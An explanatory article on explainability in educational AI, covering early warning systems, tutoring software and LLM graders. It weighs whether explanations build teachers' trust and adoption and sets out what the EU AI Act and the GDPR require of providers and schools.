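# Explainability in learning analytics and educational AI: trust, adoption by instructors, and fairness to learners

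## Educational AI systems and what it means to explain them

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand and improve their learning. The data come from gradebooks, attendance registers and test results, and increasingly from online learning platforms, which can log every page a student opens. Schools and universities feed these data into software that predicts which students will fail, picks the next exercise or suggests a mark. Much of this software now relies on artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who use it often cannot see how it arrives at a result. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

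Most of the predictions come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases how a set of inputs relates to a known result. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school system that wants to predict each student's grade average at the end of the year. Researchers supply the records of earlier students, including their final averages. The program predicts each average, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts the weight it puts on each input, repeating this until its predictions are close. It then applies those weights to current students. Rule-based software has no learning step and is easy to explain because a person writes its rules in advance. A simple statistical model has a handful of weights and is nearly as easy to explain, but a neural network, which chains together many layers of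 small calculations, may have millions of weights that mean nothing to a reader.

### The main kinds of system

An early warning system estimates each student's risk of failing or dropping out, so that staff can step in. One of the best known, Freshman OnTrack, needs no AI. University of Chicago researchers devised it in 1999 for the city's public high schools. Allensworth and Easton (2005), in *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation*, classify a student as on track at the end of ninth grade if she has earned five full-year credits and failed no more than one semester of a core subject (English, maths, science or social studies), and off track otherwise. Of the students who entered in 2003–04 and stayed through the spring, 60% were on track. On-track students were 3.5 times more likely to graduate, according to the To&Through Project's *Ninth Grade On-Track* (2025),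 a University of Chicago summary of the work.

The Open University, a British distance-learning university, runs a more elaborate system that combines demographic data with daily records of what each student does online. Its *OU Analyse* page describes several models that jointly produce a list of students at risk, with "justifications" beside the predictions. In a trial with 11 course teams in science and technology, tutors saw a weekly traffic light for each student: red if the system predicted that the student would not submit the next assignment, amber if submission looked unlikely, and green otherwise. The university also has a separate statistical model that predicts whether a student will complete and pass the course, according to a presentation by Whitelock (2024). A student could have a green light for the next assignment and still be unlikely to pass the course, so the reasons for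 one prediction may not apply to the other.

Tutors read these predictions on a dashboard, a screen that summarises data or predictions about learners. The one in the Open University trial also showed assignment scores and activity on the course website. *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's digital education network, describes another dashboard from Santa, a service for learning English. A teacher sees a chart of the student's proficiency in several skills next to an estimated score, and can click an icon for an explanation of how Santa calculated the score.

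Intelligent tutoring systems do some of the teaching themselves. They keep a learner model, a running estimate of what the student knows, usually split into small units such as adding fractions with unlike denominators. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe an inner loop that gives hints and feedback while the student works on a problem, and an outer loop that updates the learner model from that work and chooses what comes next. Some tutors estimate mastery by a fixed rule, such as three correct answers in a row, and others calculate the probability of a correct answer from everything the student has done so far.

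Some systems let students see the system's estimate of what they know. Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*, regard these "open learner models" as arguably the best-established form of explanation in the field. The idea is older than the current interest in explainable AI. The most thorough versions also let students see which raw data the system holds and where they came from, though few students will make the effort to look.

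An exercise recommender performs only the outer loop, choosing exercises for the pupil. In an example from Bellas and colleagues, a recommender for secondary schools assigns a pupil exercise 21, with a sentence explaining why it fits the pupil's level and a bar chart of how a group of other pupils did.

Automated grading is the oldest of these ambitions and has changed the most. Earlier programs compared a short answer with a model answer by shared words or closeness of meaning, and they often did badly when a student gave a valid answer in an unexpected form (*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, 2026). A large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, can read a free-form answer, apply a rubric (a written list of marking criteria) and write a reason for the mark. For example, a teacher might get "6 out of 10" and two sentences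 that credit the right formula and deduct for a missing unit. In legal education, tools have converged since 2025 on a design in which an expert writes the rubric and an LLM checks each answer against it, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade law answers. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) proposes that the software process marks with high confidence and a person review the rest.

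In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 American school teachers, 62% had used AI for some part of their work. Of those, 15% had used it to grade or to write feedback, which is roughly one in eleven of all the teachers polled.

The LLM's written reason for a score of 6 deserves some suspicion. The LLM generates it as it generates any other text, so even a fluent reason may have little to do with what produced the score.

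### Explaining a system and explaining a result

Writers on the subject use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely, often as synonyms. Kieser and colleagues added notes to their chapter after publication because they had attached a well-known definition to the wrong word.

Transparency concerns the system as a whole. A transparent school discloses that it uses an early warning system, what data the system uses, how it works and how often it is wrong. A student could read all of that and still not know why the system flagged her. To learn that, she needs an explanation, which is an account, meant for a particular person, of why the system produced a particular output or how it produces outputs in general.

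In the XAI literature, a "global" explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a "local" explanation covers a single case. "Missed assignments count for more than anything else in this model" is global, while "The system flagged you because you stopped logging in after week six" is local. The two can differ, since attendance may be the strongest factor across a whole school while one pupil's flag comes almost entirely from quiz marks. One form of local explanation, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the prediction by estimating how the prediction would change without that input. Another, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have altered the result. Khosravi and colleagues illustrate it with two students who have similar records except for the grade on their first assignment, one at medium risk and the other at high risk. They warn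 that several counterfactuals may fit the same student, each implying that different factors mattered, and that a reader may find them contradictory.

Some models, such as the Chicago rule, need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. A counsellor who knows a student's credits and failed courses can work out the result on paper, and the same rule explains every student's status. Kieser and colleagues, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, call this property simulatability, meaning that a user can follow every step from the inputs to the decision. Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A decision tree, which sorts students by a series of yes-or-no questions, is readable when it is small but not when it has hundreds of branches.

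When a model is too complex to understand directly, developers add explanations afterwards ("post hoc"), often by fitting a simpler model that approximates it. Khosravi and colleagues caution that the approximation can be close for some students and far off for others.

The usual reason for not always using a model that people can read is accuracy. Kieser et al. and Bellas et al. both describe a general trade-off in which simpler models predict less well. The Chicago work suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small when the inputs are good. Allensworth and Easton found that the indicator predicted graduation better than eighth-grade test scores or students' backgrounds did. They also judged that attendance, grade average, credits or failed courses would each have worked relatively well alone, and they chose credits and failures because both bore on the district's promotion rules. This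 work compares kinds of data, not a simple model and a complex one given the same data, so it leaves the trade-off open. It does show that a school should ask how much accuracy a complex model adds before accepting one that nobody can read.

### One flagged student

The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) sorts research on explainable AI in education by whether it aims to let people audit a model's mistakes, build students' and teachers' trust, or design help for individual students. An explanation that serves one of these aims may be useless for another.

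Kieser and colleagues work through an imaginary early warning system that predicts who will fail a final physics exam. Its developers test it on 1,000 students whose results they already know. It flags 80 students, 30 of whom failed. Of the 920 it doesn't flag, 20 failed. The system is right about 93% of the students, but a system that flagged nobody would have been right about 95%. Suppose a school buys it, and this year it flags a sixteen-year-old called Dana.

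Dana wants to know what she can do about the flag and whether the school's records are correct. The explanation "Three of your problem sets are missing, and if you had handed in two of them, the system would not have flagged you" gives her a task for the week, and something to dispute if she handed one in on paper. Doing that task doesn't guarantee that she will pass. The system relies on a correlation between missing work and failing, so handing in the work may clear the flag without teaching her any physics.

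Her father may never have heard of the system. A plain explanation of what the flag means, including that 50 of the 80 flagged students in the test passed, will help him more than a list of inputs. He will also want to know what help the school is offering, who can see the flag and whom to call about it.

Dana's physics teacher has to decide whether to act, and knows things that the data leave out. For example, Dana may have missed problem sets because she was in hospital for two weeks. The teacher therefore needs reasons specific enough to check against what they know about Dana, and some indication of how sure the system is about her. In the test, the system's precision, the share of flagged students who go on to fail, was 37.5%, but this is only an average. Kieser and colleagues point out that a teacher is dealing with one student, and that a system is seldom equally confident about every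 student.

The head of the school must decide whether the system is worth its price and the staff time it takes, and Dana's problem sets hardly matter to that decision. At the rate in the test, 80 flags mean 80 conversations, 50 of them with students who would have passed anyway, while 20 students who are going to fail get no conversation. A global explanation is useful here because, if it shows that nearly every flag comes down to absences, the attendance office could draw up the list for free.

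An outside auditor, perhaps from an education authority or a data protection regulator, should not have to take anyone's word. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that auditors and regulators may demand evidence, often rigorous documentation, of compliance with legal and ethical standards. In Dana's case, that means a record of the data and model version behind her flag, so that the auditor can reproduce it, and error rates for different groups of students. *SoK* sets a comparable standard for grading, which counts as auditable when an outsider can check the marking standard, its application to each script and the final decision.

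### Trust, reliance and adoption

Developers and officials hope that explanations will make people trust these systems and use them. Trust and use are separate outcomes, and researchers measure them differently.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. For a teacher, this means being willing to depend on a system whose errors could do harm. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, for example by asking teachers how much they agree that they would act on the system's warnings.

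Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether a person follows the AI's advice. In a typical experiment, a teacher marks an essay, sees the AI's mark and then settles on a final one. The teacher marks first so that researchers can tell whether she had already chosen the AI's mark. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this sort. Researchers also need to know which pieces of advice were correct, because over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Counting how often people agree with the AI cannot distinguish the two, since someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will look like an excellent judge. Seven of the experiments concerned education or learning, but 20 of the 22 recruited novices, so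 they offer little direct evidence about experienced teachers.

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. A tutor may not trust the traffic-light ratings at all but still follow them because the university assigns support calls by colour. Another may trust the system so much that they stop checking it, in which case greater trust means more over-reliance.

Adoption means actual and continued use. The best evidence for it is a record of who opened the system, how often and for how long. *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues, 2023) studied the degree to which 559 Open University teachers used OU Analyse. Weaker measures are often used instead. By 2020 tutors on all of the university's undergraduate courses had access to the dashboard, which establishes availability but not use. The Ipsos figures are teachers' own reports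 of what they do. A stated intention to use a system is weaker still. Adoption also does not imply reliance, since a tutor can open the dashboard every week and ignore the names marked in red.

### Low and high stakes

How much an explanation matters depends on what happens when the system is wrong. Kieser and colleagues class practice platforms and automated feedback as low-stakes, and the scoring of important exams, university admission and early warning systems as high-stakes. A badly chosen exercise wastes ten minutes and the pupil can often tell that it was too easy, whereas a wrong grade can lose a student a place at university, and the student may never find out that it was wrong.

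Early warning systems are a difficult case because their official purpose is to help students. Kieser and colleagues consider the worst error to be missing a student who then fails without having been offered support. That holds if a flag leads only to support, but a false alarm also does harm if teachers expect less of a flagged student or a school uses the flag to steer her away from a demanding course.

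The stakes depend on how a school uses a system's output, not just on the kind of software. A tutoring system's estimate that a twelve-year-old has not mastered fractions is harmless when it only determines the next day's exercises. If the school uses the same estimate to decide who enters the advanced maths class, the child and her parents have a much stronger claim to know how the system produced it.

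## The argument that explanation brings trust and adoption

Parents may want to know how a system judged their child simply because the judgement matters to the child. Researchers who call for explainable educational software usually add the practical reason that teachers will use a system more if they can see why it produces its results. They reason that an explanation helps a teacher understand the system, which leads her to trust it, then to accept its recommendations, and finally to keep using it.

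Most papers go straight from explanation to adoption and skip the steps between. Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026), in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, propose a way for universities to certify exam questions written by an LLM. They state that learning analytics research shows that "transparency fosters trust and improves instructor willingness to adopt AI-based systems", but cite no source. Kieser and colleagues cite a source for the claim that people need explanations to trust AI, but none for their next claim, that better explainability brings acceptance and wider adoption. The review *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026) treats explainability as essential because students, teachers and administrators need to see the reasoning behind a decision to make good use of it.

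According to the *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gaowei Chen presented evidence that teachers take up AI decisions more readily when those decisions are transparent. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from across fields and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This relationship is real but weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust.

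The correlation between explanation and use also weakens as the number of steps between them grows. If each step works only through the one before it, this correlation is the product of the correlations along the way. Four steps of 0.5 each, which would be respectable in research on attitudes, give a correlation of about 0.06. Every step in the argument could therefore be right, and explanation could still make little difference to how many teachers open the dashboard.

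### Where the steps come from

This argument's account of trust comes from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention if nothing prevents them. A tutor may trust a list of at-risk students and intend to act on it but have no time to phone the students.

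Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (how well the machine does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A feature attribution such as "three missing problem sets" covers only process. Information about performance would include how many of last year's flagged students went on to fail. Lee and See recommend that designers show people both process and performance.

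*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* adapts Hoff and Bashir's (2015) model of trust in automation for a study of chemistry teachers. The model draws on 127 earlier studies and divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of a particular system, by reputation or experience. An explanation mostly affects learned trust, so it may do little to increase the trust of a teacher who distrusts all software or has a heavy marking load.

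Researchers usually use the technology acceptance model to explain the step from acceptance to use. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) asked 152 users of four computer programs how much each program improved their work and how easy it was to use. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and perceived ease of use at 0.45. The correlations with the future use people predicted were 0.85 and 0.59. All of these figures rely on self-reports. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) was an early attempt to improve on this by measuring people's actual use of an email system.

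Later versions of the model added influences such as colleagues' opinions and the software's relevance to the job. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, report that the most elaborate version explains 40% to 53% of the variation in people's intention to use a system, but only about 36% of the variation in actual use.

Davis's model does not include trust. In the model, an explanation is a design feature, which can affect use only by changing how useful or how easy to use the system seems. An explanation could raise one and lower the other. Reasons beside a student's name make a dashboard more useful if they help a tutor decide what to say on the phone, but harder to use if they take two minutes per student to read. The model therefore supports the argument only where the gain in usefulness outweighs the extra effort.

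The third theory, procedural justice, concerns the people affected by a decision. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the research in the 1970s, and its central finding is that people care about how an authority reached a decision as well as about the outcome. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews the evidence, much of it from courts. One study looked at litigants in nine American states who had been through arbitration and could reject the award in favour of a trial. Whether they accepted it depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than on the size of the award (0.20).

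Applied to a school, the theory implies that a student will accept a low mark more readily if she can see that the marking was fair. It is less clear how the theory applies to software, because a fair procedure involves more than an explanation. Litigants in MacCoun's review valued being treated with respect and having the chance to tell their side. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge, and that the gap narrows when litigants get a hearing and when the AI's decisions are easier to interpret.

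In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of explaining an algorithm's decision and of letting people change it. They had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide goods among themselves with the help of a fair-division algorithm. Learning the algorithm's rules did not by itself make people think the result was fairer. An explanation of who got what, and why, raised some people's sense of fairness and lowered others'. Letting the group change the allocation raised perceived fairness across the board. If students are like these participants, an appeal that can change a mark will do more to make it seem fair to them than an explanation of how the software chose it.

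### Reasons that do not depend on trust

Explanations could be worth having even if they didn't make anyone trust or use a system more. One reason is that people cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Kieser and colleagues connect this to European law, which gives people affected by automated decisions some right to understand and challenge them. If a grading program takes off a mark for a missing unit, a student who did include the unit can point to it in her answer. This works only if the stated reason is the real one. Otherwise she may show that the unit is there without correcting whatever actually lowered her mark.

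Another reason is that someone has to answer for the decision. Kieser and colleagues hold that people should make the final decision when the stakes are high. A teacher who signs a grade has to justify it to the student and perhaps the student's parents, and it isn't enough to say that the software gave it. Teachers seem to want this responsibility. In a small case study in *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026), eight tutors received recommended goals for their students, with reasons. They found the system helpful for planning but generally wanted to make the final decision on the goal.

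Explanations can also expose errors. Yaacoub and colleagues describe software that labels exam questions by the kind of thinking they demand, such as recall or analysis, and highlights the words that most influenced the label. An instructor with no training in machine learning can then see whether the label is based on relevant verbs like "compare" and "justify" or on something irrelevant, such as the length of the question. Explanations also help developers. Kieser and colleagues examined a widely used language model and found that it associated "field" and "experiments" more with mechanics than with electricity, although physicists use both words in both areas. A grading tool built on that model could have the same bias.

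This last reason is in tension with the argument from trust, because an explanation that exposes a mistake ought to make a teacher trust the system less, at least in that case. The workshop report describes early results from a comparison in which teachers who saw the AI's reasons trusted its feedback more and were readier to act on it, but also spent more time questioning it. Both effects could be good if the teachers questioned the feedback that was wrong, but the totals for trust and questioning don't show whether they did.

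### Objections and replies

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", which means trust that matches what the machine can do. They describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust should also vary with the task, because a machine may do one thing well and another badly.

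In its test, the imaginary early warning system that flagged Dana was wrong about most of the students it flagged. A teacher with appropriate trust would treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, rather than conclude that the student was going to fail. An explanation that made every flag look convincing would raise the teacher's trust and make her judgement worse.

Defenders of explanation mostly accept this and reply that explanation is how people arrive at appropriate trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that opacity prevents people from matching their trust to a system's abilities, and they want schools to teach this skill. Svetec, Divjak and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Responsibility for Building Trustworthy Learning Analytics in the AI-Era*, call for explainable algorithms "to enable trust" but warn against blind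 trust. They distinguish trust, a belief, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* asks for "appropriately critical trust". This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If explanations work in this way, they should lower trust in a bad system, so they may not increase sales as a developer hopes.

An explanation can persuade without informing, so real explanations may not work in this way. Lee and See collected cases in which surface features had this effect, such as a formal photograph of the author that made a research article seem more trustworthy, and detailed pictures that led pilots to follow a system's advice more blindly. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which instils trust by presenting selected information, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them judge for themselves.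 A vendor's short paragraph on how its product works could be either. MacCoun sees a similar danger in procedural justice, where authorities can manipulate people who care about respectful treatment by offering it in place of a fair result.

Two recent experiments are relevant, though neither took place in a school. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who received explanations followed the AI's correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them. They were not measurably worse at overruling incorrect advice, so the explanations helped on balance. However, the paper cautions against taking this as evidence that people had learned to tell good advice from bad. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also used its explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who consulted the underlying evidence tended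 to trust the AI less. One participant reported checking the AI's claims because they did not trust it. These correlations do not show whether explanations created trust or whether people who already trusted the AI were content with explanations.

Better-designed explanations may answer part of the objection. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, cites earlier work in which plausible but wrong reasons misled people. It also cites work in which explanations helped by showing where the AI was likely to fail, and work in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the explanation before deciding. In the study itself, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. For grading, that would favour a program that quotes the line where it took off a mark over one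 that comments generally on clarity.

Detail can also confuse people. Lee and See found that the amount of supporting information has to suit the time people have for a decision. A teacher with 30 students and ten minutes has very little. Svetec and colleagues note that teachers and students do not always understand learning analytics. One response is to show a short reason and keep the rest a click away. Lee and See suggest also simplifying the algorithm itself. They think a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can judge when to rely on it.

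The strongest objection to the final step is that teachers may care more about other things. Davis found that usefulness mattered more than ease of use, and a teacher may judge usefulness by whether the system is right and saves her time, neither of which requires an explanation. The chemistry-teacher study found that the prospect of a lighter workload separately influenced adoption. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, in *What Explains Teachers’ Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, argue that teachers' trust depends on how much they expect to benefit from a system and how many concerns it raises.

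Who built a system may also matter. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a digital platform showing their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of the calculation, but these hardly affected whether they intended to use the platform. They trusted it largely because researchers, not a company, had built it.

An explanation can make a system more useful. A tutor who sees only a risk score has to work out what is wrong, but if the system adds that the student has not logged in since week six, she has something to ask about. This seems true of early warning systems and much less so of a recommender that picks tomorrow's exercises, because few teachers will want a reason for each one. A fair test would compare an explained system with an unexplained one that is equally accurate and takes no more of the teacher's time. Otherwise, researchers may attribute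 the effects of a better product to the explanation.

### What each step predicts

Researchers can test each step separately, and evidence for one step does not establish the next. Procedural justice and the reasons that do not depend on trust lead to separate predictions.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation improves understanding | Teachers who see explanations predict more accurately what the system will do with a new student | They feel better informed but predict no better, or the explanation misdescribes the model |
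| Understanding raises trust | Trust rises with tested understanding; on the "appropriate trust" version, it rises for correct outputs and falls for wrong ones | Trust rises equally for correct and wrong outputs, or rises without any gain in understanding |
| Trust leads to acceptance | Teachers who trust the system more follow its advice more often | Teachers report more trust but make the same decisions |
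| Acceptance leads to use | Records show that staff with explanations open the system more often and for longer than staff without them | Stated intentions rise and the records do not change |
| A fair procedure makes a bad result acceptable | Students with disappointing marks accept them more readily after an explanation, even though the marks stay the same | Only students with good marks call the system fair |
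| Explanation helps people contest decisions and find errors | Students win more justified appeals, and teachers correct more wrong outputs without overturning more right ones | Appeals and corrections stay the same, or teachers let more errors through |

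## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), those duties promote trust and the uptake of AI in sensitive areas. Bellas and colleagues point out that the Act never states that an AI system must be explainable. Instead, it requires the company that makes a high-risk system to inform the school, and the school to tell students that it uses the system. Students can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions.

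Under the Act, a system's maker is its provider and the organisation that uses it is its deployer, so a software company is usually the provider and a school the deployer. The Act applies only to software that infers its outputs from the data it receives. The Chicago on-track rule probably falls outside it, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people have written.

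### Which educational uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and four of them concern education. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Use listed in Annex III | High-risk example | Example outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one | Software that evaluates applicants' transcripts and test scores | A chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
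| Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that proposes marks for tests that count towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool whose feedback never affects a grade |
| Assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter | A placement tool that recommends beginner or advanced classes to staff | A tool that suggests courses to students from their own stated interests |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Software that watches faces and keystrokes in an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

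A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person has the final say, so a program that only proposes marks is included even when a teacher confirms each one.

A provider can still exempt a listed system that does one of four limited jobs. The system may carry out a narrow procedural task, such as calculating a weighted average of marks teachers have already given. It may improve finished human work, for instance by checking an exam paper for ambiguous wording. It may compare completed decisions with past ones, so that a person can look into a teacher whose marking has suddenly become harsher. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating application documents, without making the assessment itself. The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

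These exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically process personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as performance or behaviour. Most software that makes predictions about individual students therefore cannot use them. However, the draft applies this rule unevenly. It exempts software that analyses a student's keystrokes and mouse movements to confirm a human supervisor's suspicion of cheating, although this looks very much like evaluating one person's behaviour.

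The draft does not mention early warning systems, but it treats "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement and progress" and inform teachers as not high-risk. The system that flagged Dana would probably not be high-risk either if its declared purpose is to prompt offers of help. If its purpose includes deciding whether she can move up to a higher-level course, it would fall under the third use in the table, and because it profiles her, no exception would apply.

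The provider declares a system's purpose, but schools sometimes use it for something else. Under Article 25, a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the Act, which contains this exception. A company could therefore sell a dashboard "for student support only", and a school that used it for placement would have to prove the system's quality without the company's help.

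### The complaint that the category is too broad

Kieser and colleagues object that the Act places the same heavy obligations on all educational AI. They expect the paperwork to hold back low-stakes tools that help students practise, and they ask for a finer classification.

The Commission's draft separates summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only systems that contribute to a final decision through summative assessment count as evaluating learning outcomes. Intelligent tutoring systems and adaptive practice software are outside this category, and so is an app that a student chooses to use herself, unless the app leads to a recognised certificate. A tool that picks a pupil's next exercise would therefore face none of the high-risk duties.

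The boundary between high-risk and other systems is hard to maintain in practice. In one of the draft's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. It becomes high-risk because teachers also use the reports when grading. A developer that wants to avoid the high-risk duties would have to design and market its product so that teachers don't use its reports for grading. The draft also treats as high-risk some systems that choose the most suitable next course or module for a student, which is close to what adaptive learning software does.

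A narrower category also has a drawback. Kieser and colleagues count early warning systems among the high-stakes uses, but on the Commission's reading many of them would escape the duties that come with that label. The complaint about practice software favors a narrower category, while the worry about early warning systems favors a broader one, and classifying systems by their stated purpose does not fully resolve either. The draft is not binding. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

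### What the provider and the school must do

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as schools, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply clear and complete instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable", so the Article does not oblige every provider to build in feature attributions.

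For Dana's school, the accuracy figure would matter more than any chart. The Act does not prescribe one measure for all systems. A company might advertise only the share of students its system got right, so a school should also ask for precision and the false-alarm rate, which is the share flagged among students who would have succeeded. For the system that flagged Dana, that rate is only 50 of 950, or about 5%, even though most of its flags were wrong.

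Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This comes close to Lee and See's idea of appropriate trust. The requirement rests on the assumption that an informed person with the power to overrule a system will notice its errors, and only experiments can test that assumption.

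Under Article 26, the school itself must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A teacher who can in theory overrule a proposed mark but has 90 scripts to approve in an hour has the authority without the support. The school must also check that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep any automatic system logs it holds for at least six months. In Dana's case, a school that records paper homework late would have trouble meeting the data requirement.

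Article 26 also requires the school to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, but this duty does not include explaining the decisions. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies providing public services, to assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

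Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

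The duty to explain covers the whole decision, including whatever the teacher added. Suppose software proposes a mark of 6, a teacher raises it to 7, and the final mark keeps a student off an advanced course. An adequate answer would say what the software assessed, why the teacher changed the mark and which parts of the student's work lost points. A feature attribution for the 6 would leave out the teacher, who made the decision. Because the duty falls on the school, the school cannot simply send the student to the software company.

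Article 86 does not define "meaningful", require that an explanation change the outcome, or provide an appeal. A student who learns that the software misread her handwriting must use the school's own procedure, or another law, to get the mark corrected.

### When the duties begin

Most of these rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 do not yet apply to a school's grading software.

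The amendment did not change Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026, because the article belongs to a different chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Students therefore probably cannot use Article 86 before then.

If a company puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A state school that counts as a public authority could therefore use a grading program without explaining it until the summer of 2030, and a private school with the same program might never have to explain it.

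Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Schools must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the 2026 amendment softened this because of the burden on smaller organisations.

### What data protection law already gives students

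The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers personal data whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. A school must tell people what personal data it collects about them, why, and who receives the data. Under Article 15, people can also request a copy of their data, which the school must normally provide within a month and free of charge. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak*, a case about an accountancy exam, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a risk score attached to a named student is personal data.

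Article 15 goes further for automated decisions, giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they should expect. That right is guaranteed only for decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children.

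Much educational software does not meet these conditions. A flag that prompts a tutor to phone a student hardly affects the student as a legal decision would, and a teacher who really reconsiders a proposed mark has made the decision herself. Human involvement has to be more than a formality, though. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself because lenders relied heavily on it when deciding whether to accept customers. A university might likewise be making automated decisions if it let a predicted pass rate determine who could enrol, even if a member of staff clicked "approve".

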